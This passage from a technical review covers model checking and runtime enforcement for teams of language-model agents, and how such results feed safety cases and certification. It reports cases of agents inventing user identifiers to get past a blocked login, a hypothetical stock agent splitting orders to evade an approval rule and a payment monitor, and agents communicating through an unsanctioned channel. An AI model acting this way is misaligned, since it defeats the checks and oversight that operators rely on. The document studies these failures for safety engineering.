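The final search took less than a minute for every task, but some searches covered a reduced model. When TLC ran out of time on hard tasks with many retries, the repair shortened the queues or simplified the retries in the model, while the agents in the simulation could still retry as before. In a later test with a five-minute limit, one of these tasks timed out even at the default queue length. A model with fewer retries than the real team is an under-approximation, so a pass proves nothing about the paths it leaves out. This is a serious weakness because retries also caused many of the deadlocks.

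A second difference arises because language models carry out the protocol. The monitor checks whether an agent is allowed to use a channel or lock, but not whether it does so at the right step. An agent that skips a step in its prompt can reintroduce a deadlock that TLC had ruled out.

To measure the effect, the researchers ran all 48 tasks in simulation with different kinds of enforcement. Some runs included one or two deliberate faults, such as a tool call that fails. With the small model gpt-5-mini, 432 runs of each arrangement gave these results:

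| Arrangement | Average share of objectives met | Runs that met all objectives | Runs that got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| verified steps in the prompt, with a monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| verified steps in the prompt, without this monitor | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| a mediator that handles all locks and messages | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| a shared chat room only | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

Runs that got stuck include livelocks, in which agents keep acting but make no progress. The mediator prevented the most deadlocks but could not adapt when a tool failed, so most of its runs left some work unfinished.

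With the weaker gpt-5-nano, the two arrangements with enforcement lost about 15 percentage points in the first column, and the other two lost 30 to 36. Xia and colleagues say the verified protocol reduced the loss. Their comparison suggests the reason was enforcement, because the agents without the monitor also had steps from the verified protocol in their prompts but nothing to enforce them.

A separate experiment better isolates the effect of verification. On 15 tasks, the team ran the same monitor with a protocol that had passed TLC and with one that had failed. With the verified protocols, 14.1 per cent of runs got stuck and average completion was 82.1 per cent, compared with 31.1 and 72.6 per cent with the others. The gain was clearest in tasks where TLC had found a deadlock. Results were mixed where the original problem was a search that took too long.

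One of these pairs also shows that tests can easily miss a deadlock. In the failed protocol, a developer could hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and another agent could hold the build server while waiting for the repository. TLC found this deadlock, but it didn't occur in any of nine runs. The runs without injected faults met every objective, while those with two faults met about 71 per cent on average. With the repaired protocol, all nine runs met every objective.

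These results come from simulations of tasks that the system's developers wrote, using two small models that were already dated when the paper appeared. The comparison between verified and unverified protocols should carry over to other models better than the percentages. A stronger model might follow its prompt more reliably, but it would still get stuck if it were prompted to wait for an agent that had already finished.

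### Checking before a run and during it

TraceFix and Agentproof both require the structure of the work in advance. Many language-model agents choose each step only after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no complete plan to check. A program can still check each event against a temporal formula as it happens. Agentproof can use the same automaton to check all paths of the graph in advance and to check the actual events during a run. The advance check finds faults on paths that nobody has tried. The check during a run covers only the path the agent takes, but it also works when the agent leaves the expected workflow, provided the program observes the relevant events.

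Agent-C intervenes while the language model is still writing. As Dantas and colleagues describe it, the system translates rules about sequences of actions into logical formulas. A typical rule of this kind is that a user must log in before the agent reads the user's data:

¬read W login.

A language model writes its output in small pieces called tokens. Agent-C uses a logic solver to exclude tokens that would lead to a forbidden tool call. In tests on retail and airline tasks, this raised the share of behaviour that followed the rules from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5 and from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A perfect score is to be expected from a method that makes violations impossible to write, so the rise in GPT-5's task success, from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent, is more informative.

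ProbGuard is designed to predict violations. It builds a Markov chain from recordings of earlier runs and uses it during a new run to estimate the probability that the agent will reach an unsafe state. In driving simulations, it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms. In household tasks, it reduced unsafe behaviour by about 65 per cent, while agents still completed 80.4 per cent of the tasks. It needs enough recordings from the same kind of work, and a new language model or a changed prompt could make old recordings misleading. AgentGuard, a related system, learns its model of the agent's behaviour during the run instead.

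| | TraceFix | Agent-C | ProbGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it checks | before the run | as the language model writes each tool call | throughout the run |
| What it needs | a fixed protocol | rules about sequences of actions | recordings of earlier runs |
| Response to a violation | repairs the protocol | makes the language model write a permitted call | warns before it happens |
| What it leaves open | steps that agents take outside the protocol | whether later steps can still complete the task safely | behaviour unlike the recordings |

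Dantas and colleagues report that in one study of agents that handle transactions for users, a safety system blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the system blocked one route, the agents often made up user identifiers to get past the login. A rule about the order of actions does not detect a false identifier, because the error is in the content of the call. The study used two small open models, so the exact figures may not apply to stronger ones.

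The mediator in the TraceFix experiment had a milder form of the same problem, with few deadlocks but many unfinished tasks. Agent-C did better, perhaps because it steers the agent to a permitted action instead of only blocking the forbidden one. However, nobody has compared these systems on the same tasks.

### How certain the published results are

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. They graded the evidence for nine principal claims with GRADE, a four-level scale from medical research that runs from "very low" to "high". None of the claims received "high", and seven received "very low", which means that the true value is likely to differ substantially from the published figure.

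The seven claims include the speed of Agentproof's checks, the perfect conformance of Agent-C, the early warnings of ProbGuard and the study of blocked transactions. Most rest on a single study in a narrow field, often without a measure of variation between runs. The two claims with moderate certainty are less encouraging for users. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60 per cent on a broad safety benchmark. The other is that language models usually get the syntax of LTL right, although they often get the meaning wrong.

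Even these grades are generous by GRADE's usual standards, because the researchers started each claim at "high" and lowered it for each weakness, whereas the official guidelines start observational studies at "low". They also acknowledge that their first search missed ten relevant papers that already existed, including AgentGuard. They found these when they repeated the search in September 2026.

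Newer evidence also suggests a trade-off between safety and task success, but does not confirm the earlier numbers. On a benchmark of web, mobile and robot tasks, the best agent completed fewer than 40 per cent of tasks while following all the safety rules. On another benchmark, for agents that control a body in a simulated world, an agent designed for safety came much closer than ordinary agents to combining safety with success. The trade-off therefore seems to depend on the agent's design.

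Teams of agents have received the least research. Of the seven verification and enforcement systems that the survey compares by hazard type, only Agentproof covers interactions between agents, and only partly. The verified systems in the survey handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, whereas a long programming task can take hundreds. TraceFix does check how agents interact, but it is not among the survey's 38 studies. Some of the same objections would apply to its results, because they come from a single study on simulated tasks.

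## What a model-checking result contributes to a safety case

Whoever decides whether a system may operate needs a conclusion about the system, but a model checker shows only whether a model satisfies a formula. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It therefore has to include everything else that must be true for the checker's result to support that claim.

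### The argument and its premises

Take the repaired crossing, where a signal box admits one vehicle at a time. The checker reports that G ¬(crossing₁ ∧ crossing₂) holds. To conclude that the real crossing is acceptably safe, one needs five premises:

1. The list of hazards is complete.
2. The formulas mean what the engineers intended.
3. The model covers everything the real system can do.
4. The tool is correct.
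5. The system has not changed since the analysis.

If the tool is correct, the model satisfies the formula. If the model also covers the real behaviour, the installed crossing satisfies the formula too, and if the formula expresses the intended requirement, two vehicles never meet there. The crossing is acceptably safe only if the engineers have also dealt with every other hazard that matters, and only for as long as nothing relevant changes. Some hazards, such as brake failure, will remain possible, and a person has to decide whether their risk is tolerable because no tool can make that judgement.

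If a premise is false, the result no longer shows that the system is safe, although the system may still be safe. Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each of the five premises. The probability that all of them are true is then about 77 per cent if the doubts are independent, and between 75 and 95 per cent if they are not. Raising confidence in the tool to 99.9 per cent only narrows that range to between 80 and 95 per cent, so a better tool cannot make up for a doubtful list of hazards.

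### Are the hazards complete?

The checker cannot report a hazard that nobody has listed, because no formula describes it. According to Fisher and colleagues, certification often assumes a finite set of hazards that engineers can identify in advance and that stays fixed for the system's lifetime. They doubt this assumption for systems in complex surroundings, and even more for systems that learn during operation, since nobody can then predict all of the system's own behaviour either.

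Listing each agent's hazards separately is not enough. In their 2025 report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian organisation, Reid and colleagues warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They describe six ways in which teams of language-model agents can fail:

- Errors spread from one agent to the next.
- Agents misunderstand or lose messages.
- Agents built on similar models fail on the same input.
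- Agents agree with one another instead of checking.
- An agent makes wrong assumptions about what another knows or will do.
- Each agent pursues a sensible goal of its own, and the result is bad for everyone.

An analyst can use this list like the guide words of HAZOP, asking at each hand-over between agents whether any of the six could happen. Similarity between models also affects fault analysis. If two reviewing agents use the same language model and both miss an error, that may be a single fault rather than two, like two sensors failing because they share a power supply. *Challenges in Safety Mitigation and Assurance of Multi-agent Complex Systems* (Faulkner and Nicholson, 2023) discusses such common-cause failures as one of the problems of assuring multi-agent systems.

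Fisher and colleagues suggest another way to identify hazards when an agent takes over a person's job. Engineers can start from what the person's licence tests, then add the relevant laws and their justified exceptions, the assumptions built into the controls, and the abilities everyone takes for granted in a person. These abilities are the easiest to miss. No rule requires a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, because any pilot would notice if one were missing. In one real case, an engine exploded and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts. The pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely, but software would need to be explicitly given a way to reach the same conclusion.

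None of this proves that a list of hazards is complete. A safety case can only show that the search was systematic, that people with different knowledge took part, and that someone adds to the list after incidents and near misses.

### Do the formulas mean what was intended?

Besides the specification errors described earlier, a formula can express a rule exactly and still miss the rule's purpose. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a retailer has one agent that keeps products in stock and another that limits the cash tied up in unsold goods. When the cash agent starts delaying purchases, the stock agent marks every order as critical. The cash agent then requires the chief financial officer's approval for any order above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999.

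The formula

G(order above $10,000 → approved)

holds throughout. Meanwhile the company loses its bulk discounts and suffers both shortages and surpluses, although each agent meets its own target. A formula that limits the total value of unapproved orders in a week would expose the problem, but only if someone had thought of splitting.

The evidence for this premise comes from review by people who know the rule's purpose and from tests on forbidden paths and deliberately bad agents. Regulators can help by stating how much work the system must do. As Fisher and colleagues point out, an automated air traffic controller could keep the sky free of conflicts by grounding every aircraft, unless the requirements include a minimum level of traffic. Experts may still disagree about what a rule written for people requires of a machine, and model checking cannot resolve that.

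### Does the model cover the real behaviour?

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report from the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages through an unsanctioned channel. A model of the system that left out this channel could not have shown its effects.

Agents can communicate through anything that one can change and another can read, such as a shared folder, even if no design document describes it as a channel. A cautious modeller could include a channel from every agent to every other, which means 90 channels for ten agents. If each channel is either empty or holds one message, the number of global states may grow by a factor of 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷. It is usually more practical to remove the shared resource, or to restrict it so that it cannot carry messages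 and then test that restriction on the real system.

Several kinds of evidence can support the claim that a model is broad enough. Engineers can check the program itself, as AJPF does, so that no separate model of the code can differ from it, though the environment used in the check may still differ from the real one. They can also replay recordings of the real system and check that each one is a path of the model. A recording that doesn't fit proves that the model is too narrow. If all the recordings fit, the model may still lack behaviour that has not happened yet. Fisher and colleagues warn against relying on models that a program has extracted from recordings, because checking such a model certifies only the runs already observed.

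*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), a report on an April 2024 seminar, describes formal proofs of safety as dependent on context. Formal models usually cover only a system's core safety functions, and how to represent the context around them systematically is still an open problem.

The gap is widest where a neural network interprets sensor data. Requirements are written in terms of objects such as pedestrians, but the network processes pixels, and nobody has a general method for connecting the two. The participants thought it unlikely that formal models of neural networks would become feasible, but they reported successful experiments with verifying the parts of a system that make decisions and plan paths. A safety case for such a system therefore needs separate evidence, mostly from tests, that the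 facts in the formula are true when the sensors indicate they are.

### Is the tool correct?

A model checker is a program and may contain errors. A false alarm does little harm, because an engineer can replay the counterexample and see that the model doesn't allow it. Wrongly reporting that a property holds is more dangerous, because there is no counterexample to replay.

Running a second, independently written checker is a simple precaution, and planting known errors, as in the first aircraft study, also helps. Aviation has a more formal process called tool qualification, in which the applicant collects evidence that a tool is dependable enough for its intended use. NASA notes that formal-methods tools have rarely gone through it. Between 2014 and 2016, contractors simulated the qualification of the model checker Kind 2 and of Java PathFinder, on which AJPF is built, to see whether it was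 feasible. These simulations didn't give either tool official approval.

In the same programme, Wagner and Cofer examined a way to avoid qualifying the model checker at all. The checker produces a certificate of its result, and a separate program checks the certificate. For a safety property, the certificate can be a set of states. In the repaired crossing, it lists the eight states that the system can reach, and the second program has to confirm that

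- the starting state is on the list
- each of the 14 moves out of the listed states leads to a state on the list
- the hazard is not on the list.

A model checker that finds no path to a hazard can output a list of states as evidence. A second program can then check that the list includes every initial state, that every transition from a listed state leads to a listed state, and that no listed state is hazardous. If all three are true, no path of any length reaches the hazard, however the model checker produced the list. The second program can be short enough for a person to inspect, so its correctness is much easier to establish than the model checker's.

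However, the certificate concerns the model as the tool received it, so an error in the translation from the engineer's notation would still go unnoticed.

### Has the system changed?

Developers update software, replace sensors and add agents, and each change can make an old proof irrelevant. For changes to approved aircraft software, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), from the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, calls for a change impact analysis. The applicant has to identify what changed, what the change affects and which checks to repeat, then carry out those checks and summarise the results.

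When a team of language-model agents is changed, whether earlier evidence still applies depends on the kind of evidence. Reid and colleagues warn that rewording a prompt or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent, so earlier simulations may no longer apply. A proof that covers every option the language model could choose still holds after a change of prompt, but not after the addition of a tool, because the checker never explored the option of using it.

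If a program derives the model from the code, engineers can rerun the check after every update. The rest of the safety case is harder to keep current. Troubitsyna and colleagues say that safety cases for autonomous systems have to change as field data arrive and the system takes on new tasks, but that they are difficult to update automatically because they have no standard structure. When a robot learns a new behaviour, someone has to check it either offline, which takes the robot out of service, or during operation, which requires very fast methods. The surroundings can also change even if nobody changes the system, for example when traffic doubles or longer vehicles begin to use the crossing.

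### Comparison with other methods

Other methods of assessment need similar premises, and the methods differ mainly in which premise is weakest. Reid and colleagues ask whether a test covers all relevant cases, whether it measures what it should, and whether its results carry over to real use. These questions correspond to the premises about hazards, formulas and the model, respectively.

| | Model checking | Simulation | Testing the real system | Expert hazard analysis |
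|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | every path of the model | only the runs performed | only the runs performed, often far fewer | whatever the experts think of |
| Realism | only what the model includes | from toy scenarios to detailed replicas | highest, if test conditions match real use | draws on experience, but nothing runs |
| Main cost | writing and validating the model and formulas | building and calibrating the environment | equipment, staff and designing test cases | the experts' time |
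| Skill | logic and modelling | programming, statistics and knowledge of the setting | test design and knowledge of the system | knowledge of the field and a method such as STPA |
| Best at finding | rare orders of events, deadlocks | effects that build up over long interactions | faults in sensors, hardware and installed software | missing requirements and unlisted hazards |

Reid and colleagues call simulation the workhorse of pre-deployment testing for teams of language-model agents, but they list several reasons why its results may not hold in deployment. Short runs can end before the agents adapt to one another, and a simulated environment can look realistic in general without matching the specific setting where the system will operate.

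To allow for differences between simulation and real use, one proposal is to multiply the failure rate p found in simulation by a safety factor n. If 2 of 1,000 runs fail and n is 5, the estimate for real use is 1 per cent. Someone has to choose n by judgement, and the method does not work when no run fails, because the estimate is then zero whatever n is. After 1,000 independent runs without a failure, the true rate in the simulator could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Multiplying that limit by 5 gives a more cautious estimate of 1.5 per cent.

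A model checker can find rare events because it explores a path however unlikely it is. It also works on unfinished designs, whereas testing requires a system that runs. But Fisher and colleagues describe its results as "garbage-in, garbage-out" and consider writing the model and the formulas the biggest obstacles to its use.

There is little data on how much this work costs. Published studies usually report computing time, such as the 12 hours that AJPF needed for one vehicle of the platoon, but not how long people spent on the model. Fisher and colleagues compare the methods' costs without giving figures. They report that railway engineers reserve formal verification for the most critical functions, mainly signalling and braking, because of its cost and complexity, and that companies can have difficulty finding qualified engineers. Without measurements of effort, nobody can work out in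 general whether another month is better spent on a model or on tests.

In practice the methods work best together. Experts identify the hazards, the checker finds paths to them, and each path can become a script for a simulation or a test on the real system. If the real system does not follow the path, the model is inaccurate. If a simulation produces behaviour that is not in the model, the engineer adds it and runs the checker again. Reid and colleagues recommend moving from simple simulations to an isolated realistic environment, then to a small pilot, and finally to full use with monitoring. They also recommend investigating any disagreement between stages before going on, and caution that a pilot often has more human supervision than the final system, which can hide coordination failures.

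### Monitoring the model's assumptions

A runtime monitor like the farm robot's can check for violations of the model's assumptions as well as for the hazard itself. For example, it can check that a vehicle reports leaving only after it has left, or that a decision takes at most 0.25 seconds. These checks give the most direct evidence of whether the model still fits the system, but they can only cover assumptions that someone has written down and whose violations the available sensors can detect.

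Let a mean that the monitored assumptions are true and h that the hazard occurs. If the rest of the model is accurate, a proof that relies on these assumptions establishes

¬h W ¬a

for the real system, so the hazard does not occur before an assumption fails. After that, the proof no longer applies. The hazard may follow an hour later, or in the same instant.

A warning therefore helps only if there is enough time left to act on it. Suppose the barrier at the crossing sticks open while one vehicle is inside and a second is approaching at 10 metres per second. The second vehicle brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. If the monitor and the brakes take half a second to react, it travels another 5 metres before it starts to slow. If it is 12 metres from the crossing when the barrier fails, it stops 3 metres inside, even though the monitor detects the violation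 correctly.

The response can also be dangerous in itself. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a vehicle that stops on the crossing blocks it for everyone else. In a team, the other agents may continue to act on the assumption that the stopped agent will do its part. Engineers should therefore include the response in the model and check it like any other behaviour, for instance with

AG(alarm → AG ¬h),

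which requires that the hazard be unreachable once the alarm has sounded. In the example with 12 metres left, this formula is false.

Fisher and colleagues conclude that runtime monitoring is unsuitable for properties whose violation is unacceptable even if it is detected. They cite work on monitors that detect when a model's assumptions fail, but add that the example in that work is simpler than any real autonomous system. For personal assistants that can spend money, they suggest blocking any payment above a threshold. The retailer's stock agent would evade such a monitor by splitting its orders, so the monitor would also have to add up related payments.

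### What certification accepts

Fisher and colleagues define certification as an independent body's decision on whether a system complies with the regulations. They stress that this is a legal assessment, not a scientific one. The body needs to know which kinds of evidence count. Civil aviation has the most explicit rules for model checking.

The main document for aircraft software is DO-178C, and its supplement DO-333 explains how to use formal methods with it. DO-333 defines a formal method as a formal model combined with a formal analysis, and model checking is one of the three kinds of analysis it covers. The 2011 version of DO-178 is still current, according to *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*, a page by RTCA, which publishes both documents. The European equivalent of the supplement, EUROCAE's *Formal methods supplement to ED-12C and ED-109A* (2012), is also still in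 its original edition. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, lists DO-333 in its guidance.

EASA recognises these documents as one acceptable way to show compliance, but an applicant may not use the supplement alone. The applicant's plan must state which objectives apply to which parts of the software and how the planned work meets them. A model-checking result is therefore evidence for particular software development objectives, alongside reviews, tests and other analyses, and does not by itself show that the aircraft is safe.

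NASA expected applicants and regulators to need more guidance than the DO-333 supplement provides, so Boeing and Rockwell Collins prepared worked examples for them in a study that began in 2012. The study produced NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*.

The larger difficulty for multi-agent systems is that these rules cover the software of only one aircraft. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) identified growing interaction and integration, within aircraft and across the air traffic system, as the main source of new certification problems. Approving each aircraft's software separately would miss the kind of hazard found in the air traffic study, in which an aircraft follows new instructions and nobody tells the others.

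Standards for road vehicles have a similar division. ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers functional safety, meaning the risks from faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. It adapts the general standard IEC 61508, which recommends formal methods at all but the lowest level of required safety. The hazard in the original crossing involved no fault, so it fits better under ISO 21448, which covers systems that can be dangerous even when they work as designed. Participants in the 2024 seminar found that standard notoriously ambiguous about how to assess machine learning. Fisher and colleagues also warn that when cars from different manufacturers have to cooperate, as in a platoon, an assessment may require companies to disclose trade secrets.

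Their own proposal divides an autonomous system into three layers and matches the evidence to each:

| Layer | What it does | Example in aviation | Place of model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| reactions | responds directly to the surroundings | autopilot | possible, but needs continuous mathematics or a coarse abstraction |
| rules | follows explicit rules in normal situations | Rules of the Air | widely used |
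| principles | decides what to do when the rules do not fit | airmanship | some studies, mostly of BDI agents |

This separation would let a regulator ask for proof where it is practical and for other evidence elsewhere. The framework is a research proposal, not a standard, and Fisher and colleagues acknowledged that most of the systems in their examples were unlikely to be certified at the time. The examples also cover only systems that operate alone. Fisher and colleagues argue that the framework extends to groups, such as platoons and swarms of drones, but they do not work out how.

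Their railway example shows what such an extension would have to cover. A train currently receives permission to enter a section of track from trackside equipment or a control centre. Research projects have examined whether trains could make this decision themselves, which would require each train to reliably know its position and communicate with the others. Railway approval is among the strictest of any industry and already includes formal methods for critical software, but Fisher and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how anyone could officially approve such a system.
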